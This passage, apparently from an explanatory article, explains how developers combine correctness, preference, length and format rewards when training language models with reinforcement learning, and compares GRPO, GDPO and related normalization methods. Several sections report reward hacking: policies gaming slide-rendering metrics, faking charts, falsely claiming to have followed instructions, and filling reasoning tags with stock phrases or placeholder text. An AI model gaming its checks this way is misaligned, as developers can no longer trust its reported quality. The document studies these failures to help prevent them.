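Several developers have since described their reinforcement learning in enough detail to place it among these arrangements. They include Alibaba (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), Mistral (*Magistral*, 2025), Moonshot AI (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025) and Nvidia (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). DeepSeek followed its V3.2 report with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

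| Recipe | Prompts with checkable answers | Other prompts | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Verifier, in a stage of its own | Rules and two kinds of learned scorer, in a later stage | Sequencing, then apparently routing |
| *Magistral* | Format, correctness, length and language, all by rule | None | Gating and summing |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Answer checks and unit tests | The model's comparisons of its own responses | Routing |
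| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Outcome, length and language | Judge model with criteria for each prompt | Routing within one stage |
| *GLM-5* | Right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning, then a stage of agent tasks | Rules and two kinds of learned scorer, in a later stage | Sequencing, then distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Verifiable rewards on many tasks, then software engineering | Preference reward, in the last reinforcement learning stage | Sequencing |
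| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules or test cases, for separate specialist models | Judge model with criteria, for separate specialist models | Separate training, then distillation |

The recipe in *Magistral* has no preference reward, because Mistral trained only on mathematics and code, but it combines a gate with a sum. A response with the wrong format gets 0, and the verifier doesn't grade it. A response with the right format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct. Mistral then adds 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in one language, and subtracts up to 0.1 if the response comes close to the length limit.

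Among responses that pass the gate, these weights make correctness matter most. A correct response earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.2. But format takes priority at the gate, where a correct solution without the required tags gets 0, less than a wrong solution that has them.

### What the learned scorers have to go on

A learned scorer may receive only the prompt and the response, or it may also receive a correct answer or a list of criteria. This makes a large difference when scoring the polished response that answers "78". A judge given the correct answer, "77", can compare the two, while a preference model given only the prompt and the response has to detect the error without a reference.

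DeepSeek made this distinction before R1. The reward model described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) checked free-form answers against a correct answer where one existed. For creative writing, it gave a score from the question and the response alone.

Qwen3's general stage covers more than 20 kinds of task and uses both types of learned scorer. For some prompts, the earlier model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against a reference answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* explains that this avoids rejecting correct answers just because they don't fit a strict format. For a broader range of prompts, a preference model trained on human choices scores the response without a reference answer, to make the model more helpful and engaging. Rules score tasks such as following instructions and keeping to the required format.

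The judge with a reference answer is a learned scorer, but it functions more like a verifier. A reward described as "model-based" can therefore measure either correctness or preference.

Other developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. For general prompts, DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a generative reward model, a language model that writes an evaluation instead of only outputting a number. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that each prompt has its own rubric. A rubric for the prime number problem would catch the polished wrong answer if it included "the answer is 77", but not if it covered only clarity and tone.

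For subjective tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 generates several responses and ranks them itself, comparing pairs against three sets of criteria. The first describes the general values Moonshot wants, the second is meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. The model can still weigh most of these criteria against its existing preferences.

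A model that judges its own responses may miss the errors it made in writing them. To counter this, Moonshot keeps training the judge on responses to problems with checkable answers. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes this as grounding subjective judgments in verifiable data. The two rewards stay on separate prompts, but the correctness reward helps shape the judge that produces the preference reward. It is unclear whether better judgment on mathematics carries over to poetry.

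Moonshot's later models extend reinforcement learning to a wide range of tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) trains on text and images together, and *Kimi K3* (2026) covers general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort.

DeepSeek-V4 also uses the policy as its own judge. DeepSeek dropped the conventional preference model, which needs a lot of human annotation, and applies reinforcement learning to the policy's judging as well as its writing. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this gives robust scores with only a small, varied set of human annotations.

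In GLM-5's general stage, Z.ai combines rules with both kinds of learned scorer. According to *GLM-5*, models that output only a score are efficient and consistent but easier to exploit, while generative ones are harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai also adds responses written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy and formulaic prose.

The company had used a similar blend for an earlier model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques to reward instruction-following. In a run on that task alone, the score on a separate instruction-following test rose in step with the reward. If the policy had mainly been exploiting the reward, the test score should have lagged behind.

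### One stage or several

Developers disagree about whether to train on all their rewards at once. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, to balance the different abilities and avoid the forgetting that often comes with separate stages. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that different domains need drift penalties of different strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

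Nvidia took a mixed approach with Nemotron 3 Super. It first trained on all its verifiable tasks together, so that every update reflected the full range and performance didn't drop on any single task. It then trained on software engineering in a separate stage, because those rollouts take much longer to generate and would have delayed the rest. *Nemotron 3 Super* explains that preference training came last, to improve instruction-following and the overall quality of interaction.

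*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller Nvidia model trained in the reverse order, with preference training first and then reinforcement learning on tool use and software engineering. The tool-use training raised the model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use, from 48 to 56. That figure doesn't show whether the later training made the model worse at conversation.

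Qwen3's later training stages did not undo an earlier gain, at least on one test. Its reasoning stage used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier, and raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Alibaba then fine-tuned the model to answer with or without a chain of thought and ran the general stage, which included preference rewards. The finished model scored 85.7 on the same test, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

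### Training separately and merging afterwards

By 2026, two developers had added a step that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. They train the abilities separately, or in stages, and then combine them in one model through on-policy distillation. The final model, the student, generates its own responses. A teacher model that has already learned the relevant skill then computes the probability it would have given each token.

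In *GLM-5*, the advantage of a token is:

advantage = log(probability under the teacher / probability under the student)

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is about 0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in ordinary GRPO. Z.ai also no longer needs to sample a group of responses for each prompt.

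Z.ai uses this step to restore skills that later training stages weakened. The teachers are the checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages, and the prompts come from those checkpoints' training sets. Training on mathematics problems with the reasoning checkpoint as teacher can therefore restore what the model learned in the reasoning stage, even if the general stage weakened it.

DeepSeek-V4 replaces V3.2's mixed stage with distillation. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist teachers, each with its own prompts and rewards, then trains one student to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them. DeepSeek compares the models' probabilities for every possible token, because using only the token that the student chose gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. *DeepSeek-V4* presents distillation as a practical way to avoid the performance loss often seen when developers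 mix rewards in one run. Six months earlier, V3.2's report had recommended a mixed stage as the way to avoid forgetting.

With distillation, the developer does not have to weigh a correctness reward against a preference score, because the student receives neither. The developer still has to choose how many prompts of each kind to use and how much weight to give each teacher. A teacher that has learned to exploit its reward could pass that behavior on to the student.

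### Reward hacking that developers disclosed

Some of the clearest examples of reward hacking come from rewards that a program computes. Z.ai trained a specialist model to write slides as web pages, and its reward included measurements of the rendered page, such as the width and height of each element. The model learned to cut off content that was too long and to manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the measurements without producing a good layout. Z.ai changed the rendering program to close these loopholes. *GLM-5* reports that the share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92% after the full training process.

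*CogEvol* reports a similar problem with its slide reward. When the developers added rules about charts, the policy began to imitate charts with styled text, which the rules didn't cover, so they added a penalty for fake charts. The rules went through five versions, each of which fixed what the policy had just learned to exploit. In both cases the policy exploited the rule-based part of the reward, so developers can't assume that only the learned part needs monitoring.

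Some instructions need a language model to judge whether the response followed them. Another possible exploit is for the policy to claim falsely that it did. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes an extra check that Moonshot added to look for such claims.

A reward can also change text that it never scores. During preference training for Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge compared only final answers, yet responses quickly became longer, mostly in the reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) distinguishes this from reward hacking, since the reasoning could not have influenced a judge that never received it. Nvidia added a reward for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt. Only high-quality responses get an extra bonus for brevity, so that the policy doesn't learn to write short, poor answers. This bonus is another example of gating, with quality as the gate and brevity as the second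 reward.

### What the reports leave out

The weights are the detail most often left out. Mistral publishes the weight of each term, but the accounts of Qwen3's and GLM-5's general stages and DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed stage give none. DeepSeek-V4's report says only that each teacher's weight typically reflects its relative importance. When a response receives more than one reward, a reader needs both the weights and the range of each score to work out whether the curt "77" or the polished "78" would score higher.

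Papers often don't make clear whether a response receives more than one reward. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists three types of reward for its general tasks but doesn't say whether one prompt can use more than one of them. *GLM-5* calls basic correctness a prerequisite for all further optimization, which sounds like a gate, but it gives no formula, so correctness could equally be one term in a sum.

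Readers also can't tell from a stage's name alone which rewards it uses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that includes chat and safety alongside mathematics and code. A program can check only part of what makes a chat response good, so readers can learn little from the label "verifiable" about how Nvidia scored those responses.

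## What adding rewards does to the training signal

When a developer adds two rewards, GRPO normalizes the total. The reward that varies more within a group has more influence on the update, even if the developer considers the other one more important.

### Four rollouts, two rewards

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the prime number problem. The first two reach 77, the third is the polished response that reaches 78, and the fourth reaches 75. The verifier gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a preference model with no fixed range gives them 0.2, 0.5, 3 and 1. The totals are 1.2, 1.5, 3 and 1, with a mean of 1.675 and a standard deviation of 0.785.

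| | "77" | "77" | Polished "78" | "75" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advantage from correctness alone | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage from the sum | −0.60 | −0.22 | 1.69 | −0.86 |
| Advantage from the sum, preference scores divided by 20 | 0.98 | 1.01 | −0.89 | −1.11 |

These advantages come from a worked example, not measurements. Unless stated otherwise, this and the worked examples below use the standard deviation that divides by *n*.

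With the plain sum, the update makes both correct responses less likely and strongly reinforces a polished wrong one. Dividing the preference scores by 20 gives the correct responses the highest total rewards again. In this group, any weight on the preference score below about 0.36 would do the same. Below about 0.27, the polished wrong response would also get a negative advantage.

Because GRPO subtracts the mean, what matters is how much the scores spread, not how large they are. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for how closely the advantage follows each reward:

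correlation(reward, advantage) = (variance of the reward + its covariance with the other rewards) / (standard deviation of the reward × standard deviation of the total)

A correlation of 1 means that the advantage rises and falls exactly with the reward, and −1 means that it moves in exactly the opposite direction. For the plain sum above, the formula gives correlations of 0.91 for the preference score and −0.41 for correctness, so on balance the update favors incorrect answers. After the division by 20, the correlation is almost 1 for correctness and −0.70 for the preference score.

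Dr. GRPO has the same problem. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but this only scales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so the polished wrong answer still gets the highest advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward compared the output with a reference translation, and the other measured readability. The readability scores varied more, and under GRPO a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise them by not translating. On the Chinese task, the share of its outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. It reached 70.7% when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation.

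### A small weight can have a large effect

Giving the preference score a small weight limits its influence only if correctness varies within the group. Suppose all four attempts had been correct, with the same preference scores as before. The correctness reward then adds 1 to every total and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only the preference scores are left, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight. The advantages are −0.89, −0.62, 1.67 and −0.16 whether the weight is 1 or 0.05.

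This may be what the developer wants when all four answers are right, because the preference score then decides between correct responses. But the advantages are the same when all four are wrong, and the update then gives full-strength reinforcement to the wrong answer with the highest preference score. With the correctness reward alone, the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for a method that has no answer key and instead rewards agreement with the majority answer. The method's auxiliary reward is too small to change which answer gets the higher total reward, but it still produces advantages of ordinary size when all the responses in a group agree. Such groups become more common as the policy becomes more consistent, so a small auxiliary reward can gain influence during training even though its weight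 stays fixed.

Adding a second reward can cause problems when every attempt at a prompt is wrong. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for speed. In those cases, the speed reward determined the update, which often led to reward hacking, so they discarded prompts with no correct attempt.

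The effect can be larger still when an algorithm normalizes over more samples. The largest possible advantage in a group of *n* samples is the square root of *n* − 1, which is 1.73 for a group of four. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward at each step, and the software pooled up to 200 steps before normalizing, so a single step could have an advantage of about 14. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction, however small the coefficient on the extra reward.

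Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the variance falls by a factor of 100 while the noise stays the same, the bound becomes 100 times as large.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, raises a related objection. Developers sometimes give higher-priority rewards a larger scale, for example by penalizing a dangerous plan much more than an uncomfortable one. GRPO rescales rewards separately within each group, so a group whose plans differ only in comfort can produce advantages as large as a group whose plans differ in safety.

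### Advantage collapse and GDPO

Adding rewards before normalizing also discards information about which rewards a response earned. In the plain sum above, a correct response with a preference score of 0.2 and a wrong response with a preference score of 1.2 both total 1.2, so they get the same advantage.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further loss, which it calls a collapse of the advantages, that occurs even when the totals differ. With two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. (The paper divides by *n* − 1 in the standard deviation. Dividing by *n* would give −1 and 1.) A rollout that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that beats it on a single reward.

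Their remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each reward separately before adding them. For rollout *i* and reward *k*:

advantage_k(i) = (reward_k(i) − mean of reward_k in the group) / standard deviation of reward_k in the group

combined advantage(i) = w₁ × advantage₁(i) + … + wₙ × advantageₙ(i)

A last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards:

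final advantage(i) = (combined advantage(i) − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

The batch covers the rollouts for all prompts in one update, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last step doesn't change the order of the rollouts within a group. In the paper's experiments, training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

In the example with two rollouts, GDPO gives advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of (0, 2), twice the values for (0, 1). But it still gives the same advantages for (0, 1) and (1, 2). Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts with equal totals, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, and they state that GDPO gives these rollouts non-zero advantages. This is incorrect when the rewards have equal weights, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

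A larger number of distinct advantages doesn't guarantee a better ranking, either. GDPO gives these results for the four attempts at the prime number problem, before the last step:

| | "77" | "77" | Polished "78" | "75" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized correctness | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Normalized preference | −0.89 | −0.62 | 1.67 | −0.16 |
| Combined, equal weights | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.67 | −1.16 |
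| Combined, preference weight 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | −0.16 | −1.08 |

Both correct responses now have positive advantages, which is an improvement on the plain sum, but the polished wrong answer still has the highest advantage. Putting the two rewards on the same scale gives them equal influence, which is not enough for a developer who wants correctness to come first.

One way to keep every correct answer ahead of every wrong one is to give the preference score a smaller weight, and GDPO makes that weight easier to choose. After normalization, the correctness scores of a correct and a wrong answer in the same group differ by at least 2, while two preference scores in a group of *n* differ by at most √(2*n*). A preference weight below √(2/*n*) therefore guarantees this ordering, whatever the preference model's scale. The limit is about 0.71 for a group of four and 0.35 for a group of 16. In a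 plain sum with an unbounded preference score, no fixed positive weight guarantees the ordering.

However, it applies only to groups with both correct and wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, GDPO still reinforces the one the preference model scores highest.

### Tests on tool calling

Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, argument names and argument values matched the reference. The results below are averages over five training runs and come from a public test of function calling.

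| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger one. Reinforcement learning with either method accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained models.

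When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the correct-format rate was 0%. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, but a more specific reason may be that the format reward was too weak to learn from. Without the division, a group split evenly between the best and worst correctness scores has advantages of 3 and −3, while a group that differs only in format has advantages of 0.5 and −0.5.

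### Mathematics with a length limit

In the second comparison, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct.

In the 1.5B model's training run, both GRPO and GDPO reached almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. Length was the easier reward to learn because a model can write shorter responses without getting better at mathematics. The correctness reward then recovered, more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

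The researchers then tested the models with up to 32,000 tokens per response, sampling 16 responses to each question. The results on AIME were:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

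The length reward lowered all three models' accuracy on AIME with both methods, though less with GDPO. On easier tests it lowered accuracy only slightly, and sometimes accuracy rose. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.2% with GRPO and 53.8% with GDPO.

GDPO kept more responses within the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five tests. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. The accuracy gains are less certain than the improvement in meeting the length limit, because averaging 16 responses from one trained model doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

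### Why a smaller length weight changed little

An obvious response is to make the length reward count for less. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four length weights on the 7B model, with these results on AIME:

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
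| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Accuracy improved somewhat as the weight fell, but the models kept limiting length almost as strictly until the weight reached 0.25. Even then, more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit, compared with 14.4% before training. The researchers' explanation is that a model tends to maximize an easy reward unless its weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

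Normalization adds to this because GRPO cancels the length weight when all 16 attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong. Short responses are then reinforced as strongly at a weight of 0.5 as at 1.

The weight does matter in a mixed group, but a moderate reduction may not be enough. Suppose that eight of 16 responses are correct, and that only one response, a correct one, exceeds 4,000 tokens. Its advantage is:

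| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO, before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| 0.75 | −0.42 | −1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

At a weight of 0.75, both methods discourage a correct solution because it is long. At 0.5, GRPO barely reinforces it, and GDPO ranks it below the wrong answers that met the length limit. Of these weights, 0.25 is the only one at which neither method discourages it. GDPO penalizes the long solution more in this example because few answers in the group exceed the limit, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the penalty. The numbers would differ for other groups, but the example shows why halving a weight may not change what the policy learns.

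The difficulty gap led Liu and colleagues to try a length reward that only correct answers can earn.

### Length rewards on other tasks

The effect of a length limit on accuracy depends on how much the task needs long reasoning. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a model to identify aircraft, cars, flowers and pets in photographs. They rewarded reasoning whose length fell within a set range, and varied the range from 0–20 to 60–80 characters. Accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer, so brevity and correctness didn't conflict on this task.

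A length rule may also need a lower limit. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. Without a length rule, the model's captions became shorter than before training, probably because a short caption contains fewer mistakes. An upper limit alone didn't prevent this. Results were better when captions lost their writing reward if they were less than half or more than twice as long as a reference caption.

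### Other evidence on separate normalization

Ichihara and colleagues proposed nearly the same remedy, called MO-GRPO, four months before GDPO. It normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results, but omits GDPO's last step. In their Chinese translation experiment, 5.6% of outputs were in the wrong language with MO-GRPO, compared with 68.7% with GRPO.

Simpler fixes also worked. A large penalty for text that wasn't in Chinese reduced the share to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO. On the Japanese task, the researchers rescaled each reward using a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated beforehand, which prevented the hacking almost as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, although fixed values that suit one set of texts may not suit another.

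Ichihara and colleagues paired a preference model with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer, knowing that the preference model tended to favour longer responses. GRPO raised a Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they began. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two conflicting rewards matter equally, but acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

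The strongest result in favour of separate normalization comes from image captions. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with their three rewards, each of which depends on other models' judgments and can take values between 0 and 1. With GDPO, the model's score on a test of accuracy and completeness rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0. When they added the rewards before normalizing, as in ordinary GRPO, it fell to 38.0. The pattern was the same on two other caption tests.

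In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured agreement among the model's answers, and the other measured its confidence in the tokens it chose. When they added the two rewards before normalizing, the confidence reward's contribution to the update was roughly ten times as large as the agreement reward's, and accuracy suffered. Normalizing each reward separately helped, but without a further restraint on its updates, the model still deteriorated after about 240 steps.

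Independent comparisons on tool calling and code are less favourable to GDPO. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, repeated the tool-calling experiment and tested the models on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5B model, 33.82% against 32.55%, but lower with the 3B model, 35.58% against 36.27%. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four models to write code with seven rewards and measured the average share of problems solved on four tests:

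| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO performed about as well as GRPO except on the largest model. CorrGRPO, the researchers' own method, did best at every model size. It adds rewards as GRPO does, but divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, so that a reward with a wide range doesn't determine the size of the update.

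However, CorrGRPO doesn't change the order of the rollouts in a group. For the four attempts at the prime number problem, it gives advantages of about −0.68, −0.25, 1.90 and −0.97. The polished wrong answer still gets the highest advantage, and its lead is larger than under GRPO. The method therefore relies on the developer to choose sensible weights.

### Rewards that the policy has nearly learned

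The main criticism of GDPO is that a reward almost every rollout already earns in full can still have a large effect on training, because GDPO scales up the small differences that remain. A reward has no effect if every rollout earns it in full.

Take the four attempts again, but replace the preference score with DeepSeek's language reward. Suppose that 1% of the words in the first correct response are in the wrong language, so that the language rewards are 0.99, 1, 1 and 1:

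| | Correct, 1% wrong language | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GDPO, equal weights, before the last step | −0.73 | 1.58 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

GRPO treats the stray words as a trifle. GDPO ranks the correct response that contains them below both wrong answers.

He et al. make this criticism in general terms, and note that GRPO has a milder version of the problem when leftover noise in one reward is as large as the real differences in another. Their method, SAW, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, both measured over the whole batch, so rewards that have become nearly uniform count for less. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points for the 1.5B model and 1.0 points for the 3B model.

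SAW's weights reflect how much the model can still learn from each reward, not how important the reward is. In the SAW paper's tool-calling run, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and the format reward rose only later, so SAW shifted weight from correctness to format. Developers can multiply these weights by their own priorities.

That run also shows that the format reward isn't always the easy one to learn. Zhu and colleagues, who used a normalization method much like GDPO, found the opposite order in image classification, where the format reward reached its maximum early in training. Developers may have to watch each reward during a run to see which one the policy learns first.

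*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes four failed attempts to use GDPO. The first normalized five rewards separately, and its developers concluded that this had diluted the correctness reward. With equal weights, correctness would have been only one of five equal terms. The other failures are harder to interpret because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. None of the four did better than the developers' existing method, which counted auxiliary rewards only for correct answers.

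## The format reward and how it is gamed

A format reward is an auxiliary reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in a required layout, usually each in its own pair of tags. It is typically 1 for the right layout and 0 or −1 for anything else, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results.

Developers want the format reward to make the answer easy to extract, to keep the reasoning separate from the answer, and to make the model reason before it answers. A program that checks tags can reliably achieve only the first.

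Extraction matters because the verifier reads the answer from a fixed place. A response that reaches 77 but states it only mid-sentence may get no correctness reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists format rewards among the tools developers use to deal with this. Separation matters when another component needs only one of the two blocks, as with DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model, which scored only the final summary. A format rule can confirm that both blocks exist, but the model may still have put its working in the wrong one.

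Neither a format check nor a correctness reward can establish that a model reasoned. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker of final answers cannot distinguish careful deduction from a guess with invented working.

### Some hard cases

A simple checker for the prime number problem might give the format reward if the response contains both pairs of tags in any order, and the correctness reward if any boxed number is 77. All of the responses below would earn both rewards from this checker.

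| Response | Stricter rule | Problem with the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between the reasoning tags, then 77 | Require a minimum length of reasoning | Filler of that length passes |
| "Thinking process here" between the reasoning tags, then 77 | Reject known stock phrases | A new stock phrase passes |
| 77 first, then the reasoning | Require the reasoning tags to come first | The policy can write one token line there and put the working in the answer block |
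| 75, 77 and 78, each in its own box | Allow only one box | A sound solution that also boxes an intermediate result fails |
| Answer tags around 78 in the middle of the reasoning, and around 77 at the end | Require each tag exactly once | A response that only mentions a tag fails |

Rules about the order and number of tags work fairly well because a program can check them. The verifier also has to be strict about which answer it grades. If it grades only the last boxed answer, a list of guesses earns the correctness reward only when the last guess is right.

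Empty reasoning is harder to deal with. It isn't always a fault, since a capable model may be able to add eight small primes without writing anything down. Requiring a minimum length would teach the model to pad. A developer could ask a language model to judge whether the reasoning is genuine, but a policy can exploit that judge too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a training run in which the judge tended to approve phrases that typically introduce reasoning, and about 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

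### What happened in Logic-RL

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) encountered most of these problems in *Logic-RL*, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model has to work out who does which. A puzzle with three islanders has eight possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in eight.

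Under the researchers' early rules, the policy sometimes skipped the reasoning or put it inside the answer tags. It guessed repeatedly, added irrelevant text, and resumed reasoning after answering. It also filled the reasoning block by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here". The researchers list correct answers arranged so that the program couldn't extract them, but I wouldn't call this reward hacking because it would normally lose reward.

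The revised rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the answer to be readable and extractable. Xie and colleagues also recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, so that the model starts inside the reasoning block. Their rules also require genuine reasoning, but the text patterns they used to enforce the layout can't detect whether the reasoning is genuine.

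The format reward was 1 or −1. The answer reward was 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. The totals are:

| Response | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Right layout, correct answer | 3 |
| Right layout, wrong answer | −0.5 |
| Right layout, unreadable answer | −1 |
| Wrong layout, with the answer counted as missing | −3 |

A policy that can't yet solve the puzzles can therefore gain 2.5 points just by fixing its layout. After that, it can gain more only by answering correctly. A well-formatted guess at a three-islander puzzle earns about −0.06 on average, while a policy that solves half the puzzles earns 1.25.

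Xie and colleagues call the final reward nearly unhackable. The trained model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19% to 89%, so it was clearly doing more than filling in tags. But that gain reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the stricter format rules contributed.

### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

The same weakness is more serious when the reward mostly measures layout, as with the checkable constraints in Tülu 3's correctness stage.

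*Tulu 3* prints responses from two runs with such constraints, several of them to a request to measure a pen in centimetres. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the policy over-optimized the reward and wrote nothing meaningful. With a coefficient of 0.1, which penalizes drift ten times as strongly, most responses were sensible, and several gave a pen's typical length as about 15 centimetres. But when the prompt asked for five paragraphs, the response contained only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". Although the paper presents this second set as examples without over-optimization, the stronger penalty seems only to have made the problem rarer.

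Later models have the same problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on IFBench, which adds a checkable constraint to an ordinary request. Three judge models rated how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the verifier but scored 2.00 for quality.

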